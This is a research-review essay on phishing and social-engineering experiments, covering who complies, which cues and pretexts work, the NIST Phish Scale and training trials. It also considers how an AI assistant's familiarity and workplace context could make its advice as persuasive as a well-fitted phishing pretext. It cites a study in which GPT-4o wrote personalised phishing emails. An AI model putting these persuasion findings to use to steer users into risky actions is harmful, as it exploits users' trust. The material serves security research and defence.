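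Knowledge of security is a poor predictor of who complies. Of 11 tests of self-reported security knowledge in Sommestad and Karlzén's review, five linked more knowledge to less compliance, five found no significant relationship, and one linked more knowledge to more compliance. The Maryland students who said they understood what phishing was clicked more often than those who had never heard of it. Differences in who answered the survey may partly explain this, since 70% of the students who opened the email and completed the survey had clicked, compared with 59% of all those who opened it.

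Personality is no better at predicting who complies. Most tests of the standard personality traits found no significant relationship, even for agreeableness and a general tendency to trust others, which one might expect to matter.

Workload plausibly affects how many people comply, but few people have measured its effect in the field. Hydari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues in which multitasking and a heavy memory load made people worse at detecting phishing. Sommestad and Karlzén describe an experiment in which people with a lot of email paid less attention to signs of fraud but were also less likely to respond at all, so the two effects may partly cancel out. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* names workload and fatigue as possible causes of clicking, but the hospital's data couldn't distinguish them from other causes.

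Even the traits with a real effect predict very little about an individual. The test statistics in Lain and colleagues' paper imply that age and type of computer use each explain less than 0.2% of the variation in how many emails people clicked on. Much of that variation is luck, which no trait could predict, but an employer that knew everyone's age and job would still have little idea who would click next. Past clicks and the message are better predictors. Sommestad and Karlzén found that when researchers sent two different scams to the same population, the more successful one worked 5.9 times as often on average. They decided which scam was more successful after seeing the results, which inflates the ratio.

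The argument about models influencing their users therefore doesn't depend on a small class of gullible people, and an organisation can't remove the risk by keeping such people away from assistants.

### Acts riskier than a click

Outside email, researchers have tested whether people would give a caller part of an identity number, open files on a drive they had found, or run an unknown program for money.

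In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues telephoned 3,000 staff and faculty at Arizona State University during one working week in March 2017. They randomly divided the numbers into ten groups of 300 and used a different version of the scam for each group. An automatic dialler played a recorded message about a tax lawsuit, an unclaimed tax refund, withheld pay or a bonus. People who pressed 1 to continue heard a request for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a digit, then played an explanation of the study.

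Of the 3,000 people, 256 (8.53%) continued past the first message and 148 (4.93%) entered at least one digit. Some of these later said the call hadn't convinced them, and a few said they had entered false numbers. After removing the unconvinced, Tu and colleagues counted 111 people (3.70%) as possibly tricked. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been considerably higher.

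The story made a large difference. Calls that claimed to be from the tax authority possibly tricked three people out of 600, while similar calls from an invented university payroll office possibly tricked 39 out of 600. The payroll calls also came from a local area code, so the story may not explain the whole difference. The paper's abstract instead emphasises the faked caller ID. When Tu and colleagues tested this directly, by displaying the payroll office's name on the phone, the rate rose from 7.0% to 10.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that some people who entered digits named the caller ID as a reason for believing the call, but people's explanations of their own mistakes are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

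The university's journalism school identified the scam within three hours and emailed a warning to its staff less than two hours later. The telephone office began blocking the calls at about the same time because their volume was overloading the lines. An assistant advising employees individually would not overload the lines or give colleagues the same strange message to compare.

Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, simulated an attack that had no sender. In April 2015 they left 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois campus, in car parks, corridors, classrooms, common areas and outdoors. Some drives had no label, while others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files on them were really web pages, which contacted the researchers' server when someone opened them.

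People opened files on 135 of the drives (45%), the first within six minutes of being dropped. Finders took 98% of the drives. Tischer and colleagues put the share plugged in at 45–98%, because the server could detect a drive only when someone opened a file on it. The top of that range is surely too high, because finders returned 54 drives and the paper lists 36 of these as never connected.

None of the labels made people significantly more likely to open files. People opened files on 29% of the drives with a return address, the lowest rate, and on 45% of the unlabelled ones, although a gap of that size could be chance. Tischer and colleagues think that people mostly wanted to find the owner and didn't need the files if the address was on the outside. Of the 62 finders who completed a survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive and 18% that they were curious. But among finders who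 agreed to share their data and whose drive held both the owner's CV and holiday photos, about as many opened a photo first as opened the CV, which suggests that curiosity played a larger part than the survey answers indicate. The finders were no less expert with computers than other people at the university, and 68% said they had taken no precautions.

In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues posted a task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that invited workers to "get paid to do nothing". Workers had to download a program and run it for an hour, with no explanation of what it did. The researchers raised the payment each week for five weeks and excluded anyone they had already paid.

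At one cent, 22% of the people who viewed the task ran the program. The rate was about the same at five and ten cents, then rose to 36% at 50 cents and 43% at a dollar. In a later survey of 513 participants, about 70% understood that running unknown programs was dangerous. The higher payments attracted people who rated the danger higher and whose copies of Windows were more up to date. In half of the downloads, the program was designed to trigger a prompt on newer versions of Windows asking whether to grant it full control of the computer. The prompt had no detectable effect.

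Some workers had reasons to trust the task. Everyone clicked through a consent form for a university study, although nothing else confirmed that the study was real. On forums, workers rated the task as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software hadn't flagged anything. Both are weak evidence that a program is safe, but people rely on such signs.

In the phishing experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, only about 2% of recipients ran a program that an email asked them to run. The one-cent payment can't explain the difference between that and the 22% on Mechanical Turk, especially since raising it to ten cents changed nothing. The Mechanical Turk workers had come to the site looking for instructions to follow, while the recipients of a phishing email were in the middle of something else. A user who asks an assistant what to do is more like the Mechanical Turk workers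 in this respect.

### Cheap clicks and unfamiliar senders

A click takes a second and feels harmless, so a click rate may be a poor guide to how many people would do something that takes more effort or seems riskier. There is no standard factor for estimating one from the other. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. At the university, clicks were about four times as common as submitted credentials, though the two rates come from partly different sets of campaigns. Researchers often can't tell whether a submitted password or number was genuine, because they avoid recording it.

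Field experiments rarely go much further than this, because an experimenter can't ethically let someone send real money to a criminal or shut down a real server. Even imitations can cause trouble. In Lain and colleagues' study, the company had planned a ninth email with a request from a supposed chief executive, but cancelled it because of the confusion it caused. So the best data cover small, quick acts, and there is little data on the large acts that would do the most damage.

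The sender's identity is an even bigger difference from ordinary use of an assistant. Most of these messages came from strangers or from people pretending to speak for an organisation. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, 72% of recipients complied when the email appeared to come from a friend, compared with 16% when it appeared to come from a stranger. To its users, an assistant is somewhere between a friend and a stranger, which suggests that phishing rates underestimate how often people follow its routine advice. They could still overestimate how often people follow advice that is plainly odd or burdensome, since a phishing email hides what it is asking for.

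People don't always comply with honest requests either. Sommestad and Karlzén mention an experiment in which only about 40% of recipients clicked the link in an initial, legitimate email about phishing, and 14–17% fell for the phishing emails. Much of the apparent resistance to phishing may therefore come from people ignoring their email. That doesn't protect them from a language model's answer, which they have asked for and are waiting to read.

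Each email, recording or drive also carried only one request, and recipients had no way to get their doubts answered. An employee who is unsure about an assistant's advice can ask it whether the change is safe, and its reply may resolve the doubt.

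## Experiments on which cues and pretexts raise compliance

The content of a message predicts compliance better than the recipient's age, knowledge or personality does. In trials at UC San Diego, for example, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for an email about a password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Some researchers explain such gaps by the cues in each message, such as a deadline or a senior sender. Others look at how well the pretext fits the recipient's work, which has predicted compliance better so far.

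### Cue families and how experiments vary them

Most lists of cues are based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence. Suppose the employee with the shared folder gets an email asking her to change its settings. The email uses authority if it appears to come from the head of IT, and urgency if it gives her until tonight. It uses reward if she stands to gain something, social proof if it says the rest of her team has already made the change, and reciprocity if the sender has recently done her a favour. It uses familiarity if she knows the sender or often gets similar emails. Many lists also include scarcity, which is similar to urgency but means that something is about to run out, and consistency, which is the tendency to follow through on an earlier commitment.

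To measure the effect of one cue, a researcher would ideally write two versions of an email that differ only in that cue and send each to a randomly chosen group. This is hard because making the head of IT the sender, for example, also changes what the email can plausibly ask for and how it should sound. One remedy is to use many emails, so that a single unusually good one can't decide the result. The ageing study *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* drew on a pool of 120 simulated emails that used six of Cialdini's cues. Each participant received 60 of them, two a day for 30 days. Half imitated real organisations, and half came from invented ones.

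Another remedy is to write emails in pairs. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) created legitimate and phishing emails for an invented company. They matched each pair in topic and tone while varying features such as links, attachments and urgent language. They also gave some of the legitimate emails suspicious features, because real work emails often have them.

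### Where the results conflict

For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group during 2024. They wrote 31 templates and labelled each by the emotions it targeted, whether it used urgency or authority, whether it contained personal details, and whether it seemed to come from inside the company. Employees responded unsafely 5.1% of the time.

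Appeals to altruism correlated most strongly with failure, at 0.070 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An internal sender came next at 0.060, followed by personal details at 0.046, and curiosity and fear at about 0.02. Greed, authority and urgency had no detectable effect.

These correlations look negligible partly because the emails rarely succeeded. With each template weighted by the number of groups that received it, the altruism emails succeeded about 8% of the time and the others about 4%, a difference that would matter to an attacker.

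It's less clear that altruism caused the difference. Only six templates carried that label. Four of them were the most successful in the study, and all four imitated routine office business, such as a document to sign or personal information to update. The template that most plainly asked for help worked only 0.8% of the time, so the result may have more to do with routine tasks than with kindness. The study was also a poor test of authority, because about three quarters of the templates used it, leaving few for comparison. The study sent 13,000 emails, but the cues varied only across 31 templates, so the very small p-values in the paper probably overstate the certainty of the results.

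Other studies found effects where Tóth and colleagues didn't. Williams, Hinds and Joinson found that authority cues made employees at an international organisation with UK sites more likely to click, according to *A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019). According to *Profiler* (2022), van der Heijden and Allodi found high interaction with emails that used scarcity and consistency. Tóth and colleagues suggest that employees have grown used to urgent and authoritative messages, partly through training. That could be true, but the same cue also seems to work very differently in different workplaces. In the study by Tóth and colleagues, 2.7% of recipients fell for an email about a supposed policy breach, whereas 43.8% clicked in response to a warning about visits to forbidden websites at NIST, where new staff are told in person that they can lose their jobs for such visits.

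The type of pretext explains fairly little by itself. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* analysed 95 campaigns with almost three million emails. The median click rate was 12.2% for office-related emails and 18.6% for IT-related ones, but the ranges overlapped a good deal. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, 78% of the students sent an email about a campus festival, Quadmania, clicked on it, compared with 45% for an email about PayPal and 42% for one that used the name of the university's IT department. Each email went to a different group of 450 students, so the gap isn't chance, but with only one email per pretext, nobody can tell which feature produced it.

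Familiarity has the most consistent support. The evidence includes the results for internal senders in Tóth and colleagues' study and an experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, in which people complied far more with an apparent friend than with a stranger. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a laboratory study of 115 students and university staff, 88% fell for an email from an apparently known sender, 82% for one requesting their university login, 70% for one that imitated a shared document, and only 30% for one requesting credit card details. These laboratory rates are too high to expect in an office. The emails differed in what they asked for as well as in who seemed to have sent them, so the request for card details may itself have made people suspicious.

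Social proof and reciprocity are harder to assess. Tóth and colleagues didn't label either, and an appeal to altruism differs from reciprocity because the recipient owes the sender nothing. Studies are also hard to compare because, as *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) points out, most cover a single organisation, and some academic ones cover only a university. If the effect of authority depends on the workplace, single-workplace studies will produce conflicting results even if each is sound.

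### How the NIST Phish Scale works

NIST developed the Phish Scale to help people who run simulated phishing campaigns interpret their click rates. A high rate may mean that staff are careless, or only that the email was hard to recognise. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the procedure.

The trainer starts by counting the cues in the email. The guide lists 23, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their real address, missing logos, generic greetings, time pressure, and posing as a colleague or authority figure. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes add three to the total. An email with 1 to 8 cues has "few", one with 9 to 14 has "some", and one with 15 or more has "many". An email with fewer cues should be harder to recognise as phishing.

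The trainer then rates premise alignment, which is how well the pretext fits the recipients' work. This involves giving a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 to each of five elements:

1. how closely the email imitates a workplace process
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' work
3. how well it matches current events, such as a holiday or the end of the financial year
4. how much concern it creates about the consequences of not clicking
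5. how much training or warning the recipients have had

The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth, so it can range from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is a weak fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The trainer then looks up the combination of cues and fit to find how hard the email is to detect.

| | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
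| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose a company tests its accounts team with an email about a monthly expense report. The email has three spelling mistakes, two links that hide their real addresses, a generic greeting, a missing logo, no contact details for the sender, and a deadline, and it imitates a normal work process. These add up to ten cues, which puts the email in the "some" category. The trainer scores it 6 for imitating a process, 8 for relevance, 6 for timing because it arrives at the end of the month, and 2 for concern about consequences. The team has had some phishing training, so the trainer subtracts 4. The rating is 6 + 8 + 6 + 2 − 4 = 18, which is a strong fit, and the email counts as very difficult to detect.

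If the company sends the same email to its laboratory technicians, who never handle expense reports, the trainer might score it 2, 0, 2 and 2 on the first four elements and again subtract 4 for training. The rating is 2, a weak fit, and the email is now moderately to least difficult.

The cue count includes tactics that attackers use to persuade people, such as deadlines and senior senders, as if they made an email easier to detect. Adding both to an email with eight cues would move it from "few" to "some", which could give it an easier rating. Steves and colleagues recognise that a cue can convince one person and alert another, and they expected later versions to weight some cues more heavily, but the 2023 guide still counts them all equally.

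### Whether the scale predicts clicks

Steves and colleagues applied the first version of the scale to seven exercises at NIST. The three emails with a strong fit had click rates of 20.5%, 43.8% and 49.3%, while the other four had rates between 8.7% and 11.6%. Two of those four went to the same department as the three with a strong fit, so differences between departments can't explain the gap. The warning about forbidden websites contained 14 cues, one short of the scale's "many" category, yet more than two fifths of its recipients clicked.

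But this was a weak test. Steves and colleagues used the click rates to help decide how many cues counted as "few", "some" or "many", and they rated the fit themselves, so the scale was partly built to match the results. The department was also small, with 64 to 73 people in each exercise.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a much larger test at a US financial technology company. Security staff there used the scale to sort 19 templates into easy, medium and hard, with two people rating each template independently. Each of 12,511 employees then received one randomly assigned email. They clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

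The difficulty scale predicted clicks, and recipients clicked on the hardest group of emails about twice as often as on the easiest. But difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. Both can be true because 85% of recipients didn't click even on a hard email, and the scale doesn't predict which 15% will. A doubling still matters to a company that receives thousands of such emails.

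The test couldn't show whether the cues or the fit made the difference, because the easy emails combined many cues with a poor fit and the hard ones combined few cues with a good fit. The three categories also weren't evenly spaced, since the jump from medium to hard was much larger than the one from easy to medium. *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training* (2022) derived difficulty from behaviour instead of expert scores, using data from 144 simulated attacks on more than 31,000 people.

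Rozema and Davis also doubt that the scale will remain useful now that language models can write phishing emails without the traditional flaws. In the expense example, correcting the spelling would reduce the count from ten to seven, or "few". The email would become harder for the technicians to detect, but the accounts team's rating wouldn't change, because the strong fit already made it very difficult for them to detect. As errors disappear, more of the difference in difficulty between emails will come from the fit.

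### Workplace detail in AI-written pretexts

A language model can easily add details about the recipient's work to a pretext, and Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Engineered Persuasion* whether this makes the pretext more convincing. They recruited 180 working adults in the US, who each entered their name, employer, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. At the first level, GPT-4o received only the employer. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth the coworker and the project.

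Participants saw their emails in random order. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 valid ratings.

The average rating rose from 56.6 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and a straight line fitted by Francia and colleagues rose 2.40 points per level. The share of responses in which people said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The odds of this answer rose by 28% per level, which would take someone from a 50% chance of saying yes to about 56%. Most of the evidence for an effect on this answer comes from the fourth level, since neither of the middle levels clearly differed from the first.

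These figures record survey answers, not clicks. Participants knew that every email was a simulated phishing message, the links didn't work, and the survey included no genuine emails. Choosing "open the link" in a survey carries no risk, and people who have just answered questions about phishing may be unusually alert. The survey is better evidence about which details people find convincing than about how many would act. A separate field experiment by Czybik and colleagues counted real clicks on AI-written emails.

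The participants' explanations help show why detail worked. They commented on how personal or relevant an email was, favourably 220 times and unfavourably 109 times. Favourable comments often mentioned regular tasks such as scheduling, while unfavourable ones tended to concern vague or wrong details. One participant had been asked to fetch lesson plans but didn't write any, and another's workplace didn't have the events team that the email mentioned. Detail can thus backfire, because every specific claim gives the recipient something to check against what they know.

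People were even more critical of requests that came through the wrong channel. Of 62 comments about this, 58 were unfavourable, typically because a colleague would have used a chat program or phoned. Comments about the requested action were unfavourable 123 times and favourable 38 times, and passwords and sensitive documents often raised suspicion. Opinion on urgency was split almost evenly, 43 to 39. Comments about rewards and favours were mostly favourable, 72 to 23, although greed had made no detectable difference to the behaviour of the employees Tóth and colleagues studied.

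Participants said they would open 47.3% of emails in which a named person mentioned their coworker, the highest rate for any kind of email, compared with 31.0% of those from a department or organisation. But every email that mentioned a coworker was at the fourth level, so the mention may have had little effect of its own. More detail may also make attacks harder for an employer to notice. Among responses other than opening the link, the share reporting the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share deleting it rose from 14% to 20%.

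### Why fit matters

The best explanation for these results is that a request succeeds when it looks like an ordinary next step in the person's work. Steves and colleagues describe earlier research at NIST by Greene and colleagues, who collected data from phishing exercises over four and a half years and surveyed staff in the final year. When an email matched people's work, they noticed its convincing features and discounted the suspicious ones, but they were more likely to notice what was wrong with an email that didn't match. For example, someone who never handles invoices is more likely to wonder why one came and spot its strange file name than someone who pays invoices all day.

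On this account, fit affects whether a person looks for warning signs at all. It would also explain why experiments on separate cues disagree. A deadline is normal in an accounts department at the end of the month and odd in a message about a greeting card, so its average effect will depend on which emails the researchers wrote. People also cannot protect themselves by treating cues as simple rules because, as Winokur and colleagues note, genuine work emails contain links, attachments, generic greetings and urgent language too.

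Fit is an unreliable explanation, though, because it's easy to decide after an email succeeds that it must have suited its audience. The students' festival, for instance, had nothing to do with their coursework, so it counts as fit only if the idea is stretched to include whatever people currently expect or are interested in. Rozema and Davis's study is less open to this objection because its raters followed a set procedure, but it didn't separate fit from cues. Francia and colleagues varied the details that produce fit, but they measured only intentions. An experiment that varied fit alone and counted real clicks would provide better evidence than either study.

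### Cues an assistant already has

These experiments all used emails, so applying their results to an AI assistant requires some inference. An assistant seems to have most of what makes a request fit, and it doesn't need to deceive anyone to get it. Francia and colleagues had to collect workplace details through a questionnaire, but users volunteer them to an assistant because they want a useful answer. The assistant's advice also comes through the right channel, and it looks like the next step in the employee's work because she asked what that step was.

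Months of useful answers can also make the assistant seem familiar and expert, but it has no manager's rank or power to discipline the user, and no money or favours to offer. It can't honestly invent a deadline, or offer social proof unless it knows what the user's colleagues have done. These limits may make little difference, because the evidence for authority, urgency and reward is inconsistent.

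A more serious weakness is that the assistant may not know local customs. If everyone at the company knows that only a folder's owner changes its permissions, advice to change them will seem out of place, much like the request for lesson plans. But the employee can reply that she isn't the owner, and the assistant can then suggest something that fits better. The writer of a phishing email usually doesn't get this chance, because a recipient who notices a mistake deletes the email without replying.

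Requests for passwords and sensitive documents made Francia and colleagues' participants suspicious, and familiarity and knowledge of the task might not overcome that suspicion.

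## Trials of training meant to reduce compliance

Most large employers train their staff to resist phishing, often because a regulator or insurer expects it. Everyone has to take the annual course, which is usually online videos and a quiz. Embedded training is only for people who fail a simulated phishing test, on the theory that people learn best right after a mistake.

An employer can't tell whether either method works just by watching its failure rate, because the rate also depends on the email. At UC San Diego Health, the failure rate for an email about holiday policy was 29 percentage points higher than for one about a password. An employer that sent the first email in January and the second in December could report a 29-point drop even if the training had taught employees nothing. A trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing some employees to get no training and sending everyone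 the same emails over the same months.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed such a trial with 19,789 of the medical centre's employees. In each of eight months in 2023, every employee received one of ten simulated phishing emails, and a click counted as a failure. The medical centre randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page. The training was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on. Each group also received the emails in four different orders, so that an easy email in one month wouldn't be mistaken for an improvement.

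On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, an effect very unlikely to be due to chance. But the choice of email affected the failure rate far more than training did. The holiday-policy email fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. By the end of the trial, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month.

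The average effect was small partly because the training reached few people. Before a typical email, perhaps a third of the people in the trained groups had seen a training page. If they accounted for all of the improvement, the training made them around five percentage points less likely to click. The improvement across the medical centre was still only 1.7 points, because embedded training can't reach people before their first mistake. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth.

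When employees did see a training page, they left within ten seconds more than half the time and completed the training only 24% of the time. They were about as likely to complete a repeat session as their first, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the training.

Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had received one without finishing it. The medical centre randomly chose who received the exercise, but employees decided whether to finish it. Those who did were probably more careful with email already, so the difference may not be due to anything the exercise taught them.

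Ho and colleagues argue that this kind of selection can't fully explain the result, because people who completed the plain text pages did no better than those who didn't. This is only moderately reassuring, because a reader could complete a text page by scrolling and pressing a button, whereas the exercise required an answer to every question. Among those who received general advice, 33% of sessions with the text page were completed, compared with 16% of those with the exercise, so the people who finished the exercise may have been a more unusual group. A trial that randomly required some employees to finish the exercise would give a clearer answer.

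Everyone had to take the annual course, so there was no control group, and Ho and colleagues compared employees by how recently they had taken it. Those who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year ago. This is good evidence against a sizeable benefit that lasts a few months and then fades. It can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years, which both groups would still have, or one that disappears within days.

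### A trial in which training seemed to backfire

At the company that Lain and colleagues studied for 15 months, embedded training appeared to make people more vulnerable. Half of the 14,733 participants saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as submitting a password. The page explained the test and the clues they had missed, and offered a video and quizzes, but nobody had to read it. The half with training performed 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of the emails they received), and the half without it performed 2,155 (about 3.7%).

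About the same number of people in each half fell for exactly one email, as one would expect, since nobody saw the page before their first mistake. The difference came from people who clicked on two or more emails. There were 801 of them in the training half and 647 in the other half.

A survey after the experiment suggests a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page was a security system that had just stopped a real attack. However, only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, and it couldn't show whether those who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

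In the same experiment, a short, general warning above the emails reduced clicks by 64%, and a detailed one did little better. Employees saw these warnings while deciding what to do, not weeks earlier. But only the simulated emails carried them, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

### Separating the lesson from the reminder

Failing a test can teach employees about phishing, remind them that it exists, and make them worry about getting into trouble. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They worked with a Swiss company that sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. The company randomly divided the employees into nine groups and never told people in the control group when they failed a test. Some groups received the usual training page, either immediately or through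 an email the next morning. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training.

Among people who submitted credentials in response to at least one email, the table gives the shares who did so for two or all three.

| Response to a failed test | People who failed at least once | Failed two | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
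| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training page the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning of consequences, no page | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate page and warning | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

All four responses reduced repeat failures. A warning without a lesson worked about as well as the lesson, and was better at reducing repeat clicks. Interviews with 25 employees help explain why. Nearly all of those who had seen the training page said they hadn't gone through it, typically because they were short of time or already understood that they had failed a test. Even people who had failed repeatedly could describe the usual signs of phishing. One said that, faced with a mass of email, "You just click: Next, next, next". They valued the occasional reminder to be careful.

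Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works mainly as a reminder. This seems likely, but no group received a reminder without a lesson or a threat. The numbers are also small. The 7.9% of the control group who failed all three tests were ten people. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice made no detectable difference, but the comparison group included only about 20 such people. The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing, but this didn't increase reports.

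The reminder theory may explain why embedded training helped in this experiment but not in the earlier one. The earlier emails were about two months apart on average, so any extra alertness may have worn off before the next one arrived. The theory wouldn't explain why the earlier training seemed to do harm.

### Trials with better results

Training usually works in the laboratory. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a typical design, in which 51 students used a new training tool, took a commercial course or received no training. After 30 minutes of learning, all answered 25 multiple-choice questions about phishing. Such a quiz can test whether students understood the lesson, but they know to look for phishing, whereas an employee with a full inbox has to think of it unprompted. The gains also faded in the earlier studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed,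 with quiz scores back at their old level after four or five months, and in one study after one month.

Some training has also worked when tested with real requests. Hydari and colleagues describe a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues, who sent people a simulated phishing email ten days after training. Those who had learned mindfulness techniques were less likely to fall for it than those who had received more rules about phishing or no training.

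Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues tested whether training makes people less likely to comply with strangers' requests, made in person or by telephone. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 31 people posing as strangers visited 118 employees and asked for their office keys. *Psychological manipulation*, a summary of Bullée's research by the security research centre CREST, reports that 59% of untrained employees handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had received information about scams. In the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), Bullée recalls that people often handed over the whole set, including their home and car keys. In a separate survey, only 3% of academics predicted they would hand over an office key.

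*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes an experiment in which students called 48 researchers at the University of Twente. The callers claimed that the researcher's computer was sending spam and asked the researcher to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. One or two weeks earlier, some of the researchers had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder that read "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

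Of the 26 people without training, 12 (46%) ran the program. Only one of the 11 who had received the material a week earlier did so (9%), but six of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier did (55%). Bullée and colleagues conclude that such campaigns help only in the short term. But the experiment is too small to show how quickly the benefit fades. If two more people in the one-week group had complied, its rate would have been 27%, and the benefit would have appeared to fade much less between the first and second weeks.

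The assignment to groups was also only partly random. Bullée and colleagues randomly chose which departments would receive the material, but afterwards counted anyone who couldn't remember it as untrained. This moved forgetful or inattentive people into the control group, which could have made the training look more effective than it was. CREST gives a smaller difference for the software attack, 17% with training and 40% without, but it too reports that the benefit disappeared after a longer delay, for both the software and the office keys.

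Reviews that combine many experiments are also fairly positive. *Social engineering* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) found that effective training tends to be relatively intensive and have a specific focus. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis covering studies from 2015 to 2021, found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. By a standard conversion, the benefit at UC San Diego Health was about a ninth of that.

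In the 20 companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming their normal work. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. But every employee took part in the programme, so the fall could also have come from easier emails or from people getting used to the tests. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of failures. That fits a benefit from training, but new employees are also less familiar with their company's normal emails.

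Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again, which they attribute to the immediate feedback. This figure isn't evidence that the feedback helped. If every employee had a fixed 5.1% chance of failing each of ten emails and learned nothing, 78% of those who failed would fail only once.

Rozema and Davis, whose study used the NIST Phish Scale to rate its emails, randomly assigned employees to lectures with a quiz, the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. The test email followed within three months. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained employees 9.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the exercises didn't significantly improve on the lectures alone.

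Because most employees had to complete their annual training on time, the control group had only 462 people, compared with more than 12,000 in the trained groups. That was too few to rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Training showed some sign of helping with the hardest emails, but probably fewer than 200 untrained people received one, and training seemed to increase clicks on the easy ones. There is reason for caution because Rozema and Davis (2025) had written in an earlier poster, covering about 4,000 employees, that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, but they found no significant increase in the full study.

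### Why the results differ

The trials disagree partly because participants spent very different amounts of time on the training. Volunteers in one laboratory study cited by Ho and colleagues spent 15 minutes on it, whereas most employees at the medical centre closed the page within seconds. Making training compulsory doesn't necessarily solve this, since people can finish a course without thinking about it.

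The delay before the test also matters. Quizzes often follow the lesson immediately, and the best telephone result came after one week, but employees in the large trials often waited a month or more for their next test email. The telephone leaflet also described scams much like the one that followed, which fits Bullée and Junger's finding about a specific focus. At the medical centre, by contrast, an employee might learn about a fake document one month and receive a fake parking fine the next.

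In studies without an untrained group, an easier email can also look like a benefit of training. The large workplace trials that randomly assigned people to training or no training found effects ranging from a small benefit to some harm. Overall, the evidence suggests that training can make people warier for a week or two if they pay attention to it, but that they seldom pay attention to the usual workplace versions.

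### Staff reports as an alarm

Employees were more useful as a group. Participants in the 15-month study reported only about 9% of the simulated emails, but about a tenth of those reports came within five minutes of delivery and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely arrive within five minutes. The company could then block the email or remove it from other people's inboxes.

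Employee reporting also worked on real attacks, pointing to 252 large phishing campaigns in the last five months of the study. Only 68% of reports were correct, but software filtered out most of the mistakes, leaving IT staff with about 1.5 emails a day to check. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who were told they had been right reported more.

Reports won't always come in time. In Rozema and Davis's study, someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it in nine of the 17 cases with both clicks and reports, typically about half an hour before. Training made no significant difference to this.

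### What would carry over to an assistant

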